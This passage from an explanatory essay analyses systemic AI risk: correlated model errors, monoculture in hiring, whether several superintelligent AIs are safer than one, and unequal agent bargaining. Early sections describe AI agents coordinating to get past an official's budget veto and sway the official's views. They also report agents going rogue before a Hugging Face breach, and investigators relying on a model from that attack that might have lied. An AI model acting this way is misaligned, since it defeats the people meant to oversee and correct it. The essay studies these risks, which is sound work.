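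Laws and vetoes can limit agents that have already agreed among themselves. Suppose AI agents draft a city agency's budget and want £12 million. The official who must approve it prefers £8 million, and the law allows at most £10 million. If the official rejects the draft, the agency gets the same £5 million as last year. The official would accept up to £11 million, because that is as far from £8 million as £5 million is. The agents can therefore propose the legal maximum of £10 million and get it. The law and the veto both rule out £12 million, but the budget is still £2 million more than the official wanted.

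The agents might also change the official's mind. If the two sides weighed each other's views as the AI system and its users did in the first example, they would agree on £11 million. The official would then be willing to approve £12 million, and only the law would stop the agents from getting it. A veto protects much less if its holder gets most of their information from the agents they are supposed to check.

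The official also has to find out about a problem in time to stop it. OpenAI could have shut down its agents at any moment, but they worked together for days. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, the company now plans to escalate security alerts faster and to pause some activities when staff cannot quickly work out what an alert means.

The three investigators had far too much material to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones reports that they did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had.

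## Who gains and who is harmed under each outcome

The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack relied on a model that had taken part in it, so one hidden flaw could have affected both the attack and the inquiry. How far such a failure spreads depends on how large each AI system is, how many others rely on it and how alike the systems are. These factors also largely determine whom the failure harms.

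### When one firm's trouble becomes everyone's

Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that trouble at individual companies can affect a whole national economy if a few companies are very large. Economists had long assumed that it makes little difference, because in any year some companies do badly while others do well. If a million equal firms each grow or shrink by a typical 12% a year, independently, their total output moves by only about 0.012%. With the very unequal sizes of American firms in 2008, the same 12% moves national productivity by about 0.6%. Gabaix estimated that events particular to the 100 largest firms explain about a third of the variation in American output growth. A smaller economy can depend even more on one company. In 2000, Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth.

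We can apply his formula to AI systems. Let s be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the ups and downs in each system's output, as a percentage of that output. If the systems' ups and downs are independent, the typical swing in their total output is

s × √(sum of the squared shares)

Ten equal systems each have a share of 0.1, so the squared shares add up to 0.1 and the total swings by 0.32s. If one system has 60% and nine others share the rest equally, the squared shares add up to about 0.378 and the total swings by 0.61s, nearly all of it because of the large system.

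A firm can also cause widespread trouble without being large. In November 2008, the head of Ford asked the US Senate to rescue General Motors and Chrysler, his main American rivals. The three companies shared many suppliers and dealers, and he expected a collapse at the other two to disrupt Ford's production within days. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) uses this case to introduce a general result, that the spread of trouble depends on how unequally industries rely on one another and not on the number of links by itself. Separate troubles still average out if every industry depends equally on every other, but if one industry supplies all the rest, its troubles reach everyone, however many industries there are.

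Suppose nine of the ten equal systems rely on the tenth for data, and half of any trouble at the tenth passes to each of the others. Total output then swings by 0.63s, slightly more than with the 60% giant, although the supplier produces only a tenth of the output. The cloud company that rented computers to four of five laboratories would be in the same position as this supplier.

### Ten similar systems

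So far each system's troubles have been its own. But systems with similar training may fail together, and we can measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 if their ups and downs are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If every pair of equally variable systems has the same correlation, r, the swing in the total becomes

s × √(r + (1 − r) × sum of the squared shares)

For ten equal systems with a correlation of 0.5, the expression under the root is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the total swings by 0.74s.

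| Systems | Swing in total output | Swing if s is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal, independent | 0.32s | 6% |
| One with 60%, nine sharing the rest, independent | 0.61s | 12% |
| Ten equal, nine relying on the tenth | 0.63s | 13% |
| Ten equal, correlation 0.5 | 0.74s | 15% |
| One with 60%, nine sharing the rest, correlation 0.5 | 0.83s | 17% |
| One system only | s | 20% |

Ten similar systems are therefore riskier than one very large system among independent ones when the correlation between the ten is above about 0.31. Adding more systems of the same kind hardly reduces the risk, since even a million equal systems with a correlation of 0.5 would swing by 0.71s.

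Competition among AI suppliers may therefore protect their customers less than it seems. In the market for running models, the concentration index, which is the same sum of squared shares multiplied by 10,000, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. If the suppliers' failures were independent, that fall would have cut the typical swing by about a third, from 0.68s to 0.46s. If the failures had a correlation of 0.5, it would have cut the swing by only 9%, from 0.85s to 0.78s.

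The formula leaves out users who switch to another system when theirs fails. Switching could greatly reduce the damage from a single failure if the other suppliers had spare capacity, but it would help little if their systems had the same fault.

### How alike today's models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got the answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. These results weaken the hope that competition among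 the best laboratories will produce a diverse set of AIs.

These percentages are not the correlation in the formula. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, independently of each other, so that both are wrong on 1% of questions. Even if they always chose the same wrong answer on that 1%, the correlation between their failures would be zero, because a failure by one would not change the chance that the other had failed.

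Another part of the study provides a figure closer to what the formula requires. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated 450 of these pairings themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their differences from the human ratings was about 0.65. That may be too high, because if the human raters misjudged a résumé, all the models that judged it correctly would appear to have made the same error. The newest of these models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with the leading models of 2026.

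Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when one AI checks another. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when several agents make the same mistake, their agreement looks to a human supervisor like independent confirmation. When Kim and colleagues used some models to mark others' answers, each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

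### When everyone takes the same advice

Similar systems can do harm even if none of them breaks down. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms, each hiring one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked person still available on its list.

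Suppose the three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. One of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use then gives these average values for the people hired:

| Who uses the algorithm | First firm's hire | Second firm's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| First firm only | 6.38 | 6.14 |
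| Both | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it. But both end up with slightly worse employees than if the algorithm had never existed. The second firm to choose has to work from the ranking its rival has just used, whereas its own staff would have given it a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates.

The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm is right 62% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically if firms respond strategically to the algorithm's ranking instead of just following it. For example, a firm that expected its rivals to pursue the top names might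 approach somebody further down the list.

The effect on particular people can be much larger. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, they would interview the same people and turn away the other 75%. Some of those applicants would be unsuitable, but a good applicant whom the model underrated would also get no interview at any firm.

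Other applicants would gain. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, and the applicants who found jobs ended up at firms they liked better when all the firms used one model. The applicants it ranked highest received several offers and could choose among them. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

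The gains and losses might also fall unevenly across groups. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that the overall result is more efficient when firms' rankings are more similar, but that inequality between groups may grow if those rankings agree more about one group than another.

### Whether several powerful AIs would be safer

Similarity also affects the argument that humanity would be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein present this argument by imagining that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can advocate for humanity.

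If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that none of twenty is aligned is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance that at least one is aligned is therefore about 88%, which seems much better than the 10% chance with a single AI.

This result depends on the AIs being independent. If four developers each make five of the twenty, and all the AIs from one developer turn out the same way, the chance of at least one aligned AI falls to 34%. If all four developers use the same training method, and it works for either all of them or none, the chance is back to 10%. Such methods can spread easily between laboratories.

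One aligned AI might also be too few. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity may need a "critical mass" of them. The table shows how the odds change with the number needed, assuming there are twenty independent AIs of equal power.

| Aligned AIs needed to protect people | Chance of having that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% |

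If people need five allies out of twenty AIs, they would do better with a single AI that has a 10% chance of being aligned. Shared training would also become an advantage, because it would give them a 10% chance that all twenty were aligned. A larger number of independent AIs would make things worse. Among 1,000, the aligned share would almost certainly be close to 10%, so there would be practically no chance of reaching a quarter.

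The argument therefore depends mainly on what a 10% minority could do. Under the contest function from the discussion of attack and defence, a side with a tenth of the total strength beats a united opposition 10% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and about 1% of the time if it is 2. The minority would do better if the other AIs were divided among themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and think humanity might do the same even if most AIs were not aligned. But small states usually have something their partners want, such as territory or a vote, while people might have little to offer once AIs could do all their work.

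Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs. If one aligned AI is enough, having twenty AIs is still safer than having one unless the chance of a war that destroys humanity is above 89%. If it takes four aligned AIs, that limit falls to 25%. The danger also lasts as long as the rivalry. With a 1% chance of such a war every year, even in the first case the advantage of having twenty would be gone after about 216 years, whereas people would take the risk of a single dominant AI only once.

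Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still tentatively prefer several AIs, though they say a high enough risk of lasting conflict could reverse this. Their 10% chance of each AI being aligned is only an illustration. If it were 60%, at least ten of the twenty AIs would be aligned about 87% of the time, and the case for several would be much stronger. The case is weakest when alignment is unlikely, even though people would most want a second chance then.

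### Bargaining with a stronger agent

Even if every AI faithfully served its own user, some users would have better AIs than others. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had a budget and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that every pair of models had completed.

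| Weaker model | Change in price when it sold to the strong model | Change in price when it bought from the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −14.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −7.6% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −6.9% | +1.1% |

A weak seller received about 9.5% less on average than a strong one, while a weak buyer paid up to 2% more. The effect on profit can be much larger than the effect on price. Suppose a shop normally buys something for $80 and sells it for $100. If using a weak agent means it pays 2% more and accepts 9.5% less, the shop buys at $81.60 and sells at $90.50, and its profit falls from $20 to $8.90.

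The percentages may not apply to everyday shopping. The average price in these negotiations was about $1.4 million, so expensive property affected the results far more than phones did. The weak models were also old when Zhu and colleagues tested them.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found similar differences with newer models and much cheaper goods. For a week, agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, who afterwards exchanged the items from one version of the market. In two other versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and paid $2.45 less when buying, about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was.

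The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, so other people might be less satisfied. But if users cannot tell they are getting worse deals, they have no reason to change agents, and competition will do little to help them.

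The more capable model does not always get the larger share of the gains from a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from three companies. When models from the same company bargained, the more capable one did better, and swapping which of them was the seller moved the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points. Capability did not reliably predict the division between models from different companies. When selling to other companies' best models, Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept 27% of the gains, while Google's most capable model kept 48%.

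More capable models protected users more reliably against very bad deals. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their weakest buyer agent went over its user's budget in about 12% of cases, most often when the budget was small. People with little money could therefore be harmed more, since they are more likely to use a cheap agent and less able to absorb the losses from its mistakes.

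Some of these losses are easy to prevent. Ordinary software could check every contract and reject any that loses money or exceeds the budget. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two broader proposals: a basic level of agent service for everyone, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. It says a solution is unlikely to be easy, but it also argues that personal agents could reduce online platforms' great power over their users. For instance, an agent that compared every shop would make it harder for one platform to steer people towards the products it wanted to sell. A user with a weak agent might therefore be at a disadvantage against stronger agents but still be better off than with no agent.

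### Who bears the loss in each outcome

If one AI system dominates, the person or government directing it gains the most, assuming anyone directs it. They might share the benefits widely, and there would be no rival AIs to start a war. But nobody else could insist on a share or switch to another supplier after a bad decision. The system's failures would affect everyone, with no other systems to offset them. States without their own AI would have the least protection because they could neither correct the system nor replace it.

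If many systems stay in balance, customers gain from competition, and a fault in one system does less damage as long as the others are different. Users of weaker systems bear more of the losses, because they get slightly worse prices in thousands of separate deals. A state without its own AI would be better off than under one dominant system because it could choose among suppliers, but it might not get the full benefit of there being many. Suppose there were ten equal, independent suppliers, and each one's output typically swung by s percent. If the state bought everything from one of them, its AI services would also swing by s percent, while the world's total would swing by only 0.32s percent. Splitting its purchases equally between two suppliers would reduce its swing to 0.71s percent.

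Small countries already have a similar problem with large companies. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that shocks to large firms help explain why output is more volatile in smaller countries and in those more open to trade. A small country has fewer alternatives when one company gets into trouble, whether that company is a large domestic firm or a foreign AI supplier. The two cases are not the same, though, and the study did not cover AI.

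If many systems remain and nobody is in control, the owners and customers of AI companies may do well for years. But the eventual losses could fall on everyone at once, because competition pushes every firm and government in the same direction. Darius and colleagues distinguish sudden disasters, such as a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid that blacks out a whole country, from slow damage, such as the growing political polarisation they associate with social media. People notice a blackout immediately and can start looking for the cause. A gradual loss of influence might be as hard to notice as a bad deal was for Haiku's users, and by the time people noticed, there might be no separate institution left that could fix it.
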